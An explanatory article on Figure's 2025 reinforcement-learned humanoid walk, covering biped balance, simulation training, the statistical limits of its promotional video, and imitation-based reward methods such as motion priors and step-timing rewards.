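# Figure's natural humanoid walk learned with reinforcement learning

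## What Figure announced in March 2025, and the ideas needed to follow it

On March 25, 2025, Figure, an American company that builds humanoid robots, announced that its Figure 02 robot had learned to walk more like a person. A neural network had learned the walk, including heel strikes, toe-offs and arm swings, by trial and error in simulation. Figure then ran that network on real robots with no further training. The announcement, *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, was a short post with videos. It was still online in September 2026, when Figure's new posts covered other subjects, such as the retirement of the Figure 02 fleet in *F.02 Decommission* (2026).

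Brett Adcock founded Figure in 2022, after starting the electric-aircraft maker Archer Aviation. Within about a year the company had hired more than 40 engineers from employers including Boston Dynamics, Tesla and the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), according to IEEE Spectrum's *Figure Promises First General-Purpose Humanoid Robot*. The founding chief technology officer, Jerry Pratt, had spent 20 years at IHMC, where he worked on robot balance. He later left Figure to start his own humanoid company, according to Contrary Research. Figure's first robot, Figure 01, walked in public in October 2023, as Oitzman reported in *Figure 01 humanoid takes first public steps* (2023). Figure 02 followed in August 2024, designed for factory and warehouse work, with five-fingered hands and a battery in its torso.

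### Why walking on two legs is hard

A body that stands still stays up as long as its centre of mass lies above the area that its feet cover. For a person, or a robot with a person's proportions, that area is small, and it shrinks to a single sole whenever one foot leaves the ground. The centre of mass is about three feet above the ground, so a slight lean carries it past the edge of the foot. Walking moves the centre of mass outside the area of support at every step. ASME's *Walking Before They Run* describes the swinging leg as catching a body that is already falling forward. Pratt told Scientific American in *The Clumsy Quest to Perfect the Walking Robot* (about 2016) that the leg must be in place in under a third of a second to avoid a significant fall.

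Contact with the ground also makes walking hard to control. A factory arm is bolted to the floor, so it can push or pull against its base in any direction. The ground can push up on a walking robot's feet but cannot hold them down, and it resists sideways motion only as far as friction allows. Each time a foot lands or lifts, the forces available for steering the body change abruptly, and each landing also jolts the leg.

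People manage all this with light, springy limbs that move fast enough to correct an error, which the robots of ten years ago lacked. Pratt's robot at IHMC, Running Man, recomputed its balance 1,000 times a second, far faster than a human can, according to Scientific American. But it weighed 386 pounds, and a good shove could still have toppled it. Pratt blamed the hardware rather than computation.

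### How engineers controlled walking before learning took over

The usual approach began with the linear inverted pendulum model, in which engineers treat the whole body as one mass on top of a weightless leg, moving at a constant height z. Let x be the horizontal position of the mass and p the point under the foot where the ground's push is centred. The mass then accelerates at (g/z)(x − p), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The body tips away from its foot, and the further it has tipped, the faster it accelerates.

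The equation can be solved by hand. In one solution, a foot placed at x + v√(z/g) brings a mass moving at speed v to rest. Engineers call this spot the capture point, and Pratt used it to plan Running Man's steps. With the mass three feet up, √(z/g) is about 0.3 seconds, which fits Pratt's figure of a third of a second. A robot drifting forward at half a metre per second would have to step about 15 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass to stop.

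Engineers built the rest of the controller in layers around such a model. A planner chose a series of footsteps. A second program computed a path for the centre of mass that kept the pendulum balanced over those footsteps. A third turned that path into commands for every joint, many times a second. Honda's ASIMO, the best known robot controlled this way, calculated the force, trajectory and momentum of each step. These controllers could require a lot of code. When Figure later replaced its hand-engineered whole-body control with a learned network, it discarded 109,504 lines of C++, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

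The familiar robot shuffle, with bent knees and flat feet, comes largely from these simplifications. A person's hips rise as the body passes over a straight leg and sink as the legs spread apart. The pendulum model holds the hips at a constant height, which a robot can do only by keeping its knees bent. Bent knees also avoid a numerical problem. When a leg is fully straight, a small turn of the knee barely changes the leg's length, so a program that calculates joint speeds from the desired foot speed ends up dividing by nearly zero. Flat feet help with balance because, with the whole sole on the ground, the ankle can correct the robot's balance by shifting the point p beneath the foot. When the robot is on the edge of a heel or toe, p can barely move.

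The resulting gait used a great deal of energy and still coped badly with surprises. Many robots fell over at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest of disaster-response tasks such as opening doors and climbing stairs. The winning team, led by Jun Ho Oh of the Korean institute KAIST, put wheels on its robot's knees and feet and avoided walking wherever it could.

Some hand-engineered robots also achieved a more natural-looking walk. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Robert Playter of Boston Dynamics recalled an early prototype that landed on its heel and rolled onto its toes. He called the natural gait "surprisingly hard" to achieve, and getting the leg to extend fully remained difficult even then. Jonathan Hurst, then at Oregon State University, took another approach with ATRIAS, a robot designed around a model of a walker as a mass on a springy leg. It could keep going after tripping over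 an unexpected obstacle, and Scientific American reported that its plotted movements closely matched those of humans and ground-walking birds. Neither robot needed a learned controller, so a lifelike gait on its own is weak evidence that learning was necessary. Figure's argument for learning rests more on speed of development and robustness.

### One cycle of a human walk

A gait cycle runs from the moment one heel touches the ground until the same heel touches it again. In a cycle of the right leg, the leg reaches forward, nearly straight, with the toes up, and the heel lands first, which is called heel strike. The sole then comes down and the body rolls over the planted foot. The hips are highest about halfway through this roll, as the point of contact moves from the heel to the ball of the foot. The heel rises and the calf muscles push. At toe-off the toes leave the ground, and the leg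 swings forward with the knee bent so that the foot clears the floor.

At an ordinary pace, each foot is on the ground for about 60 percent of the cycle, so both feet are briefly down together twice per cycle. Each arm swings forward with the opposite leg, which offsets the twist that the moving legs give to the trunk. A shuffling robot sets down and lifts the whole sole at once, so its gait has no heel strike or toe-off. Figure therefore singled out these two events, along with arm swing, as marks of a human-like walk.

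### Reinforcement learning as a loop

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the hand-written layers with a network that improves through practice. This network, called the policy, takes in the robot's sensor readings and outputs joint commands. At the start of training, its commands are close to random and the robot falls immediately. This practice happens in a simulator, a program that uses the forces on the robot's body to compute how it will move.

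One turn of the loop might last a fiftieth of a second. It begins with an observation. For a robot walking without cameras, this combines the walking speed an operator has requested with proprioception, the robot's sense of its own body: the angle and speed of each joint, the tilt of the torso and how fast it is turning. The policy converts the observation into an action, often a target angle for each joint. Simpler software compares the target with the actual angle and sets the joint torque, the turning force the motor applies. The simulator advances the body by one time step, and the training program computes a reward, a single number. A basic reward for walking might add points for matching the requested speed, subtract some for the energy used, and subtract a lot for a fall.

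Training adjusts the policy to maximise not just the immediate reward but the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one time step and γ is slightly below one. With γ at 0.99 and fifty steps a second, a reward's weight halves for every 1.4 seconds it lies in the future. A fall therefore counts heavily against the clumsy foot placement that caused it a second earlier.

The last part of the loop is the update. During training, the policy adds some randomness to its commands, so the simulated robots try slightly different things in similar situations. The training program compares the result of each attempt with the average for such attempts, then adjusts the network's weights to make the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. Each adjustment has a small effect, so a policy needs a very large number of them. Figure ran thousands of simulated robots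 in parallel and wrote that it collected years of data in a few hours. For example, four thousand robots simulated for five hours at real-time speed would yield over two years of walking. Once training ends, the updates stop, and the real robot runs only the step from observation to action.

Engineers still shape the outcome through the observation and the reward. Jiang (2026), in *Gait generation and motion control of humanoid robots guided by target footstep sequences*, wanted a robot to put its feet in particular places, so the observation included the positions of the target footsteps and the orientation of the body. The reward combined dense terms, which arrive at nearly every time step, with sparse ones, which arrive only when a specific event happens. In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid learned to cross stepping stones, gaps, obstacles and uneven ground without human demonstrations.

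A reward for speed, low energy use and staying upright doesn't specify how the heels or arms should move, so a policy can score well with a gait that no person would use. Figure addressed this by adding a reward for imitating recorded or designed human walking.

RL is decades old, but it came to dominate humanoid walking only after motors and computer chips improved. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that researchers had tried it before, but a robot with conventional motors broke whenever a policy went wrong in the real world. Kim's group developed electric motors that give way under impact and turn current into force so accurately that the current can be used to measure the force at the joint. These motors became cheaper over the following decade, while graphics chips made it practical to train large networks. Scott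 Kuindersma, who worked for many years on Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot, said in the same article that the pendulum model of the leg had "gone by the wayside".

The change makes it harder to understand how a robot balances, because a trained network contains no equation for balance that an engineer can read. Some of the old tasks also remain unfinished. In 2026, Quanta Magazine asked whether Atlas and Digit, the humanoid that Hurst's company Agility Robotics makes, could handle any staircase or doorway. Hurst answered "Not reliably," and Kuindersma did not think the problem was totally solved.

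### How the press received the announcement

Reporters mostly saw a modest improvement. The day after the post, TweakTown's *Figure's robots now walk a little less like C-3PO* found a clear difference between the old and new walks in Figure's comparison footage but said the gait still looked mechanical. Popular Science's *Fancy humanoid robot no longer walks like it urgently needs a toilet* described the earlier walk as a "stiff shuffle-step" and the new one as imperfect but better than what Figure had shown a month before, especially in the heel and lower leg. Live Science's headline was *Watch eerie video of humanoid robot 'army' marching naturally*, but the article said the robot moves only "somewhat naturally".

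Coverage abroad was less critical. *US startup Figure's humanoid robot walks naturally like a human* (Ngo, 2025) repeated the company's account in April without assessing it. None of the four articles describes a reporter watching the robot in person or measuring its gait, so their verdicts are impressions of a promotional video. Popular Science also reported that simulating years of walking took days, whereas Figure had written hours.

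## Figure's own account and what its videos can show

Figure's post describes the controller in the order an engineer would build it, from the simulator to the finished robots. It contains few numbers. Figure mentions thousands of simulated robots, years of data, a few hours of simulation, and torque control at a kilohertz rate, meaning a thousand or more corrections a second. The only exact count it gives of its own work is the ten robots in one of its videos.

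### From the simulator to the robot

Training begins with thousands of copies of Figure 02 in a physics simulator that runs on graphics chips. Each copy has slightly different physical parameters. Figure does not list these parameters, but published projects usually vary properties such as body mass, friction and motor strength. One network controls every copy, so it cannot depend on the quirks of a single body. Figure calls the resulting walk proprioceptive, so the network receives no visual information about the ground ahead.

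The simulated robots walk over varied terrain with motors whose responses vary, and they trip, slip and get shoved. Figure doesn't say how large any of these disturbances are. For comparison, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, pushed their simulated humanoids every ten seconds, at up to 2 metres per second.

The reward combines imitation of human walking with terms for matching the requested speed, reducing power consumption, and withstanding pushes and changes in terrain. The robot's heel strikes, toe-offs and arm swings appear in the videos because Figure rewarded them, so they are not evidence that training without that reward would arrive at human walking as the best way to move.

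Figure credits the successful transfer to real robots to domain randomization, which varies the simulated robots, and to the fast torque loop, which corrects errors in how the simulator models the motors. Figure acknowledges the difficulty, writing that a policy trained in simulation is "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots". But a policy can fail in simulation too. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot that, in simulation, climbed stairs with 20-centimetre steps almost every time but failed more and more often on scattered obstacles as they grew taller.

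Figure's largest claims are that the policy handles differences between robots, changes in surface friction and external pushes, and that it produces repeatable human-like walking "across the entire fleet". Figure also says its training method shortens development cycles.

### Years of data in a few hours

Figure's claim about years of data is the easiest to check. These are years of simulated practice, including falls, not recordings of people. If N simulated robots train for h hours and the simulator runs each one at s times real-time speed, they accumulate N × h × s / 8,760 years of experience, since a year has 8,760 hours.

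Figure doesn't give an exact number of robots, only "thousands", but 4,096 is typical in published work. Simulating that many for three hours at real-time speed gives 12,288 robot-hours, or about 1.4 years.

Rudin and colleagues measured the trade-off behind the number 4,096. Their algorithm gathers a fixed amount of experience before each update of the network. More robots gather it faster, but each contributes a shorter stretch of walking. With 4,096 robots, each one contributed 24 steps of the control loop, about half a second. The algorithm worked poorly with much shorter stretches, because it needs rewards from several steps to judge an action. Between 2,048 and 4,096 robots gave the best balance of training time and quality for their task. In November 2026, *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* still used 4,096 robots and 24 steps.

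The number of simulated robots varies widely across other projects. *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) used 1,000 humanoids, which would collect about four months of data in three hours at real-time speed. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used up to 16,384 on four graphics chips to train humanoids to copy human movements. That many would collect 5.6 years of data in the same three hours.

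The assumption of real-time speed matters too. Rudin and colleagues trained their final policy with 1,500 updates of 98,304 steps each, at 50 steps per simulated second. That is 34 robot-days of experience, collected in under 20 minutes on a single workstation chip. At real-time speed, 4,096 robots would have collected 57 robot-days in 20 minutes, so each simulated robot ran at roughly 0.6 times real time, including pauses to update the network. At that pace, two years of data would take about seven hours. A humanoid has a different body and Figure does not describe its computers, but a newer chip, or several chips, could easily cut the time to "a few hours".

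Figure's claim also looks ordinary next to published training times. *RuN* (2025) reported about eight hours of training on one consumer graphics card for a policy meant to walk naturally. *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported about twelve hours on the same kind of card. Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk in 15 minutes with a more efficient algorithm that reuses old data, though they did not train it to copy a human gait.

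A large quantity of data is little evidence of how well a robot walks. By the same arithmetic, Wu and colleagues' full training run for walking came to about 2.5 robot-years. Their policy settled after roughly 2,500 of its 40,001 updates, or about two months of simulated experience, and the remaining two years or so were extra practice.

Developing a walking controller takes longer than the few hours of simulation used to train it. Rudin and colleagues' early policies often had flaws such as a dragging leg, and the team had to adjust the reward weights to get a policy fit for the real robot. Seo and colleagues describe the usual cycle, in which engineers train a policy, run it on hardware, find something the simulator got wrong, fix the simulator and train again. Short training runs speed up this cycle, which supports Figure's argument about development speed. But Figure does not say how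 many cycles its walk took, or how long it had spent on the previous controller.

### Ten robots on one network

One video shows ten Figure 02 robots running the same network "with no tweaks or changes", in Figure's words. Figure writes that this gives it hope the process can scale to thousands of robots. The video is much better evidence about whether the network works on different robots than about how often a robot falls.

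Suppose, generously, that the video showed ten independent, unselected runs without a fall. If the chance of a fall in one run is p, the chance of ten clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent. Ten clean runs therefore cannot rule out a fall rate that high, though the actual rate could be much lower.

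Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the formula for that case and warned against concluding from so little data that a treatment is harmless. In robotics, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that a robot with 20 successes in 20 trials could still have a true success rate as low as 83.2 percent, using a slightly stricter, two-sided bound. Figure would need 299 runs without a fall to lower the upper bound on its fall rate to 1 percent.

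The length of each run also matters. If each of the ten robots walked for one minute, the record would total ten minutes. Assuming a constant risk of falling, that record would still be compatible with an average of one fall every three and a third minutes. At that rate, a robot would fall more than 140 times in an eight-hour shift.

A video selected by the company supports even less than this. Live Science described the clip as promotional, and Figure decides which footage to publish. If robots fell in 26 percent of runs, a single take with ten robots would have only a 5 percent chance of showing no falls, but a crew that filmed twenty takes would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one without a fall. Nothing in the post suggests that Figure filmed this way, but without knowing the number of takes, a viewer cannot calculate any useful limit on the fall rate.

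The runs are not independent either, because ten robots filmed together share a floor, a crew and a network, and a change in any of these could affect all ten. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports such an effect in robot arms that folded shirts. One policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After someone reorganised the lab, the same policy failed in all eight attempts, even though the researchers had matched the starting positions to the earlier ones. Ten successful walks across one floor are therefore weak evidence of how the robots would walk on other floors.

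The video is stronger evidence that the network can handle differences between robots. Robots of the same model vary slightly, for example in joint friction and motor strength, and a network that depended on the quirks of one robot would tend to fail on others. Choosing the best of many takes can make a rare success look common, but it would not easily hide a robot that fell every time. The video is therefore reasonable evidence that one network can run at least ten Figure 02 robots, for at least as long as the footage lasts.

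A viewer still has to trust Figure that nobody adjusted individual robots beforehand, and it also matters how the company picked the ten. Even if it drew them at random from the fleet, the same formula, applied to robots instead of runs, means that up to 26 percent of the fleet might be unable to walk with this network. Later production batches could also differ from the early ones in ways that ten early robots would not reveal. "Hope" is therefore a fair word for Figure's expectation about thousands of robots, but its statement about the entire fleet goes beyond what the video can show.

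### What the post leaves out

Figure's post does not give the learning algorithm, network size, reward weights or source of the human motion, so another team could not rebuild the controller from it. It also omits the walking speed, energy use, fall rate and number of trials, which a buyer would need to judge the walk. The footage that TweakTown described shows the old and new walks side by side, but Figure published no measurements comparing them.

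Of these gaps, the algorithm is probably the least important, since most published work of this kind uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. The reward weights matter a great deal. Wu and colleagues trained both an ordinary walk and a goose-step with the same general reward formula. They changed the reference motion, added terms for straight legs and kicks, and raised the weight on one knee term from 3 to 25. An engineer who knows only that Figure rewarded imitation, speed and low power consumption therefore cannot tell what gait would result.

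The missing measurements also closely match Figure's training goals. Figure rewarded the policy for following a requested speed and included power consumption in the reward, but it reports neither a speed nor a power figure in watts. It also trained for robustness to shoves, but does not state how hard a shove the real robot can take.

Zhang and colleagues' paper, posted thirteen days before Figure's announcement, shows how much a team can disclose about a similar controller. Their humanoid was 1.65 metres tall and weighed 60 kilograms, and its training, like Figure's, rewarded copying human motion. They named PPO as their algorithm, gave the sizes of the policy network's three hidden layers (512, 256 and 128 units), and included a table of reward weights. The human motion came from 37 motion-capture sequences totalling about 16 minutes, and the commanded walking speeds went up to 1.5 metres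 per second. They also measured how closely their simulated robot's movements matched human ones, and compared the result with those of five other methods.

On real hardware, however, Zhang and colleagues offered little more than Figure did. They published photographs of the robot walking and described its motion as robust and natural. Wu and colleagues gave an "estimated" success rate of 95 percent for walking but didn't give the number of trials. Kress-Gazit and colleagues complain that robot-learning papers commonly omit the number of runs, the starting conditions and the definition of success. Since other researchers leave similar gaps, it would be unfair to treat Figure's as a sign that it had something to hide.

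Figure was also writing a product announcement, which ends with an invitation to apply for jobs. A company in a competitive market has little reason to publish its reward weights, and Figure did call its results "initial". More importantly, its method is not unusual. Zhang and colleagues used the imitation part on a full-size humanoid. Seo and colleagues trained thousands of simulated humanoids on rough ground with pushes and varied physical properties, ran the policies on robots from two manufacturers, Unitree and Booster, and released their code. This work makes it plausible that Figure trained its walk the way it describes. It can't be used to estimate how often Figure's robots fall, because that depends on details of hardware and training specific to Figure.

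Figure could have compared its old and new controllers with fairly modest resources. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend defining success before the test, matching the starting conditions, and alternating between controllers within one session. They also recommend not telling the evaluator which controller is running, although this is hard to hide when the two gaits look different. The number of runs depends on how large a difference the company wants to detect. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 independent trials per controller. With ten robots, each robot would need to walk about 36 times with each controller, and somewhat more because runs that share a robot or a floor are not fully independent.

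## How copying human motion changes a learned gait

Figure published no comparison of its walk with and without the human reference, so the best evidence of what such a reference contributes comes from other teams' experiments. These suggest that imitation can change a robot's posture, arm swing and push-off, but that it often makes the robot follow commands somewhat less well.

### Why speed and balance leave the gait open

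A reward for speed and balance depends mostly on how the torso moves, and a robot can move its torso forward at one metre per second in many ways. It can take long steps on nearly straight legs or short, quick steps on bent ones, and its arms can swing, hang still or flail. Gaits that keep the robot upright and at the right speed earn nearly the same reward, so the training updates barely favour one over another. Short, flat-footed steps are probably also safer early in training, when the robot still falls often, so the policy can settle into a shuffle before it has produced anything like a human stride.

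A penalty on energy use should separate these gaits, but it can be too small to matter. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) lists every term of its basic reward for the Unitree G1, a 33-kilogram humanoid with 29 motorised joints. Matching the requested speed exactly added 1 point, while each watt of mechanical power at the joints subtracted 0.00002 points. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot's measured energy use works out to roughly 220 watts. Halving it would have added about 0.002 points, as much as correcting a speed error of 2 centimetres per second. Another term penalised moving the arms away from a default pose, which discourages natural arm swing as well as flailing.

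Stronger penalties can also produce odd gaits. When Choi and colleagues penalised the motors' work without also rewarding movement at any reasonable speed, the robot learned to travel on one leg in some training runs. The robot hopped on both feet when commanded to walk backwards, until the team added a penalty for having both feet in the air.

*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) observed that in simulation, rewards for forward progress or a target speed often lead to lopsided gaits and unnecessary limb movement. Extra penalties for effort or hard impacts took considerable insight to design and often helped only a little. Figure gives a similar reason for using a human reference, writing that without the style of human walking, a learned policy "might converge to sub-optimal control strategies". But a shuffle may well be optimal under the reward that engineers wrote, and it is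 a poor solution only if they also wanted a human style and left that out of the reward.

A robot can learn to walk reasonably well from rewards alone. *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) cites earlier work in which a symmetrical two-legged walk emerged from reward design and gradually harder training, with no recorded motion. However, it describes natural, human-like walking without motion capture as an open challenge.

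### A reward for imitation

The most direct remedy is a second reward for moving like a recording of a person. Peng and colleagues combined the two rewards in a weighted sum, which in simplified form is:

r = w·r_imitation + (1 − w)·r_task

r_imitation = exp(−k·Σ(q − q_ref)²)

Here q is the angle of a robot joint, q_ref is that joint's angle at the same moment in the reference, and the sum runs over all the joints. A robot that matches the reference exactly earns an imitation reward of 1. The reward falls towards 0 as the errors grow, and k sets how quickly. The weight w sets how much style and task each count towards the total reward.

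Peng and colleagues set k to 2 for joint angles and w to 0.7. Their full imitation reward also compared joint speeds, the positions of the hands and feet, and the centre of mass, but joint angles made up 65 percent of it.

For Figure, r_task would contain terms for velocity tracking, power consumption and robustness. A simulator can calculate the speed error and power at every time step. Robustness has no direct measure like these, but a simulated robot that falls after a shove usually receives no further reward. This equation is only a plausible reading of Figure's description, since the company's actual formula isn't available here.

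The following numbers are illustrative, with k = 2 and six joints. The shuffle is slightly better at the task, but the human-like gait is much closer to the reference.

| | Shuffle | Human-like gait |
|---|---|---|
| Error at each joint | 0.3 rad (17°) | 0.1 rad (6°) |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Imitation reward | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| Task reward | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Total at w = 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
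| Total at w = 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.88 |

The shuffle scores higher than the human-like gait when imitation has no weight (w = 0), but much lower at w = 0.7. The two gaits tie at a w of about 0.15, where the shuffle's advantage on the task, 0.10 × (1 − w), equals its disadvantage in style, 0.55 × w.

The imitation weight needed to select the human-like gait depends on how much worse that gait does at the task. If the shuffle scored only 0.01 higher, a weight of about 0.02 would be enough. So when many gaits score nearly the same, a small imitation weight can decide between them with almost no loss of task performance. If the shuffle scored 0.20 higher, the weight would have to be about 0.27, and the robot would lose that 0.20 in task performance. In real training the policy can also adopt any gait between these two, so a higher weight tends to shift the result gradually towards the recording.

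The exponential also creates a practical difficulty. On a robot with 29 joints, an error of 0.3 radians at each would reduce the imitation reward to about 0.005. When the policy is that far from the reference, a slight improvement adds almost nothing to the reward, so the policy gets little guidance. Peng and colleagues dealt with this by starting practice runs at random moments of the recording, so the character began in a pose worth learning, and by ending a run when it fell. Without ending runs at a fall, the score for a backflip dropped from 0.79 to 0.38, but neither measure made much difference for walking.

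Peng and colleagues also tested removing either the imitation reward or the task reward, with 100 simulated trials of each version. One character had to hit a target with a ball. Trained on the task reward alone, it succeeded in 93 percent of trials, by running up to the target with the ball instead of throwing it. When it was also rewarded for imitating a recorded baseball pitch, it threw the ball, but its success rate fell to 75 percent, compared with 5 percent for the imitation reward alone.

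A kicking task gave the opposite result. The character hit its target 99 percent of the time when trained with both rewards, 55 percent with only the task reward and 19 percent with only imitation. A human reference can therefore help with a task by leading the policy to a movement it would not have found alone. These results show that the trade-off can go either way, but neither task was walking, so they don't show which way it goes for gait.

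### Fitting a human walk to a robot's body

A robot cannot directly copy a recording of human motion, because its limbs, joints and motors differ from a person's. Engineers first have to convert the recording into movements the robot can make, a step called retargeting.

A crude conversion between bodies is sometimes enough. Peng and colleagues copied the joint rotations from a 45-kilogram simulated character to a model of the Atlas robot that weighed almost four times as much. A new policy trained on Atlas reproduced the walk almost perfectly, but a policy trained on the lighter character failed completely when it ran on Atlas. Atlas also learned to climb stairs from a recording of someone walking on flat ground, though its gait was awkward, which the researchers blamed partly on the unsuitable reference.

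Matching is harder when a human joint has no equivalent on the robot. Many human joints turn about three axes where a robot's joint turns about only two. Taylor, Bashkirov and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bipedal Robot Locomotion from Human Movement*, faced this problem at Sony Interactive Entertainment with a real humanoid 30 centimetres tall. They built the conversion from human to robot motion into the reward, comparing the orientations of body segments instead of joint angles. Where the robot had too few axes, they compared only the direction the segment pointed. They left unmatched joints free to move in whatever way best reduced the remaining error. The robot also earned reward for getting closer to the target pose than it had been at the previous time step.

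Human tendons store and return energy at each step, and most robots have nothing equivalent. Choi and colleagues point out that a robot can therefore move its joints like a person while its motors do quite different work from human muscles.

The reference also has to move at the right speed. In *Generate, Track, Improve*, Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) used a physics-based optimiser to adjust human recordings until the robot could perform them at a specified average speed. They then joined the results into longer clips with a generative model. For commands between 1 and 2.5 metres per second, using the optimised motions reduced the clips' typical speed error from 0.90 to 0.44 metres per second. The error fell from 0.37 to 0.23 at ordinary forward speeds but did not improve for backward walking. Because the robot is rewarded for following the clips, these errors limit how accurately it can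 learn to follow a speed command. If a robot performs its task worse when it imitates people, part of the loss may therefore come from badly prepared references rather than the human style.

### Adversarial motion priors

A frame-by-frame reference also fixes the timing of each movement. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that their characters had to stay in sync with a recording that advanced at a constant rate. A person might pause or take a quick extra step after a stumble, but these characters lost reward if they did.

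Adversarial motion priors remove the clock. *AMP* (2021) introduced the method for simulated characters, and it works in a repeating cycle:

1. A second network, the discriminator, receives pairs of consecutive poses. Some come from human recordings and the rest from the robot in simulation.
2. Training pushes the discriminator's output, D, towards +1 for human pairs and −1 for the robot's pairs.
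3. The robot earns a style reward of 1 − ¼(D − 1)², or zero if that is negative. It gets 1 when its movement scores as human, 0.75 when the discriminator is undecided at zero, and nothing when the movement scores as a robot's.
4. As the policy improves, the discriminator trains on the new movements, and the cycle repeats.

Each pair of poses typically covers about a fiftieth of a second. The robot can switch between clips or blend them, as long as each short transition resembles something in the recordings. Engineers do not have to write a formula for similarity or decide which clip the robot should follow.

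The method needs human motion converted to the robot's body, but not necessarily much of it. Choi and colleagues used 127 walking clips, about 14 minutes in total.

Its weaknesses come from its dependence on those clips. Choi and colleagues used only clips of forward walking, and after they added the prior to their basic reward, the G1 performed poorly when told to walk sideways. Training two networks against each other can also be unstable, so results may vary a lot between runs. With large, varied collections of clips, the policy can end up performing only some of the recorded movements, a problem known as mode collapse. *PRIOR* (2026) reports that human-like styles learned this way are hard to maintain on unstructured terrain, and attributes this to policies that make too little use of information about their surroundings.

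Figure's description fits either frame-by-frame copying or an adversarial prior. The phrase "rewarding the robot to mimic human walking reference trajectories" sounds like frame-by-frame copying, but Figure also writes that the trajectories "establish a prior over the walking styles", which would fit either method equally well.

### Rewards for step timing

Engineers can also specify a gait without human data by rewarding the pattern in which the feet touch the ground. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020) did this for Cassie, a two-legged robot without arms, in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*.

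The reward follows a repeating clock. When a foot should be swinging, the robot loses points for any force on that foot, so it learns to lift it. When the foot should be planted, the robot loses points for any movement of the foot. The penalties change gradually around each switch, which made learning more stable. The policy receives the clock as an input because it could not otherwise determine which penalty applied.

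Two numbers define most gaits: the fraction of the cycle each foot spends swinging, s, and the offset between the feet. The robot hops if there is no offset, and walks or runs if the offset is half a cycle. At a half-cycle offset, if s is below one half, both feet are on the ground for 1 − 2s of the cycle, or 20 percent at the human walking value of about 0.4. If s is above one half, the robot is running, and both feet are in the air for 2s − 1 of the cycle. Cassie learned to walk, run, gallop, hop and skip, and Siekmann and colleagues demonstrated these gaits on the real robot.

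This approach needs an engineer to choose the timing, along with the usual reward terms for speed, orientation and smooth movement. It doesn't prescribe joint angles, so the robot can adapt its movement more freely than if it had to follow a recording, but this also leaves most of the style undefined. The reward depends on the total force on a foot, so it cannot distinguish a heel strike from a flat landing, and it doesn't cover the arms. Step timing therefore specifies none of the three marks of human walking that Figure singled out.

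### Tracking hundreds of hours of motion

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) returns to frame-by-frame copying, but with a huge collection of movements and much more computation. This work at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a G1 to follow more than 100 million frames from 700 hours of motion capture, using 128 graphics chips for seven days.

The resulting tracking policy copies whatever movement it receives. To make the robot walk on command, a second network, the planner, turns the requested speed, direction and style into a target motion lasting 0.8 to 2.4 seconds. It can produce a new one every tenth of a second. The walking style therefore comes mainly from the planner, and the tracking policy must carry out the plan without letting the robot fall.

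Scale improved the tracking. On types of movement absent from the training data, the success rate rose from 98.0 percent with the smallest network to 99.6 percent with the largest, which cut failures by a factor of five. Luo and colleagues also compared their policy with other trackers in simulation, where it succeeded on 98.5 percent of the unfamiliar movements, against 82.0 percent for BeyondMimic, an earlier method. They note that the methods had trained on different data, so the gap could come from a better method, a larger training set, or both.

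Another test compared SONIC with OpenHomie, a controller designed for walking. At commanded speeds from 0 to 5 metres per second, SONIC stayed upright in 197 of 200 simulated runs and OpenHomie in 86. Most of OpenHomie's failures occurred above about 2 metres per second, which is already a running speed for a person, so the totals are of little use for comparing the two at ordinary walking speeds.

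The main drawbacks are the data and computing required. A tracker also needs good targets, because a stiff or physically impossible plan will produce a stiff or failed movement. Success here only requires the height of the robot's hips, hands and feet to stay within 25 centimetres of the target, so a robot could succeed and still land flat-footed. In tests of 124 movements, a real G1 completed all but one, but the average position error at its feet was 54 millimetres, compared with 29 in simulation. Copying was least accurate at the feet, where a heel strike or toe-off would be visible.

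### Comparisons from 2026

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues argued that adversarial priors help with steady, repetitive gaits and hinder explosive ones. They used a prior for walking, goose-stepping and stair climbing, and left it out for running and jumping. Their 12-joint robot had only legs, so they could not test arm swing.

The argument is reasonable, but the researchers' experiments don't establish it. According to the abstract, this selective approach beat a uniform prior on all five gaits, yet the researchers report no results for any gait trained both ways. Their training curves compare goose-stepping with the prior to jumping without it. The estimated success rates were 97 percent for goose-stepping and 83 percent for jumping, but jumping may be harder. They predict that a strong prior would make the robot too cautious when running, but they don't report a test. The gaits trained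 without a prior still followed designed joint movements, so they also relied on references.

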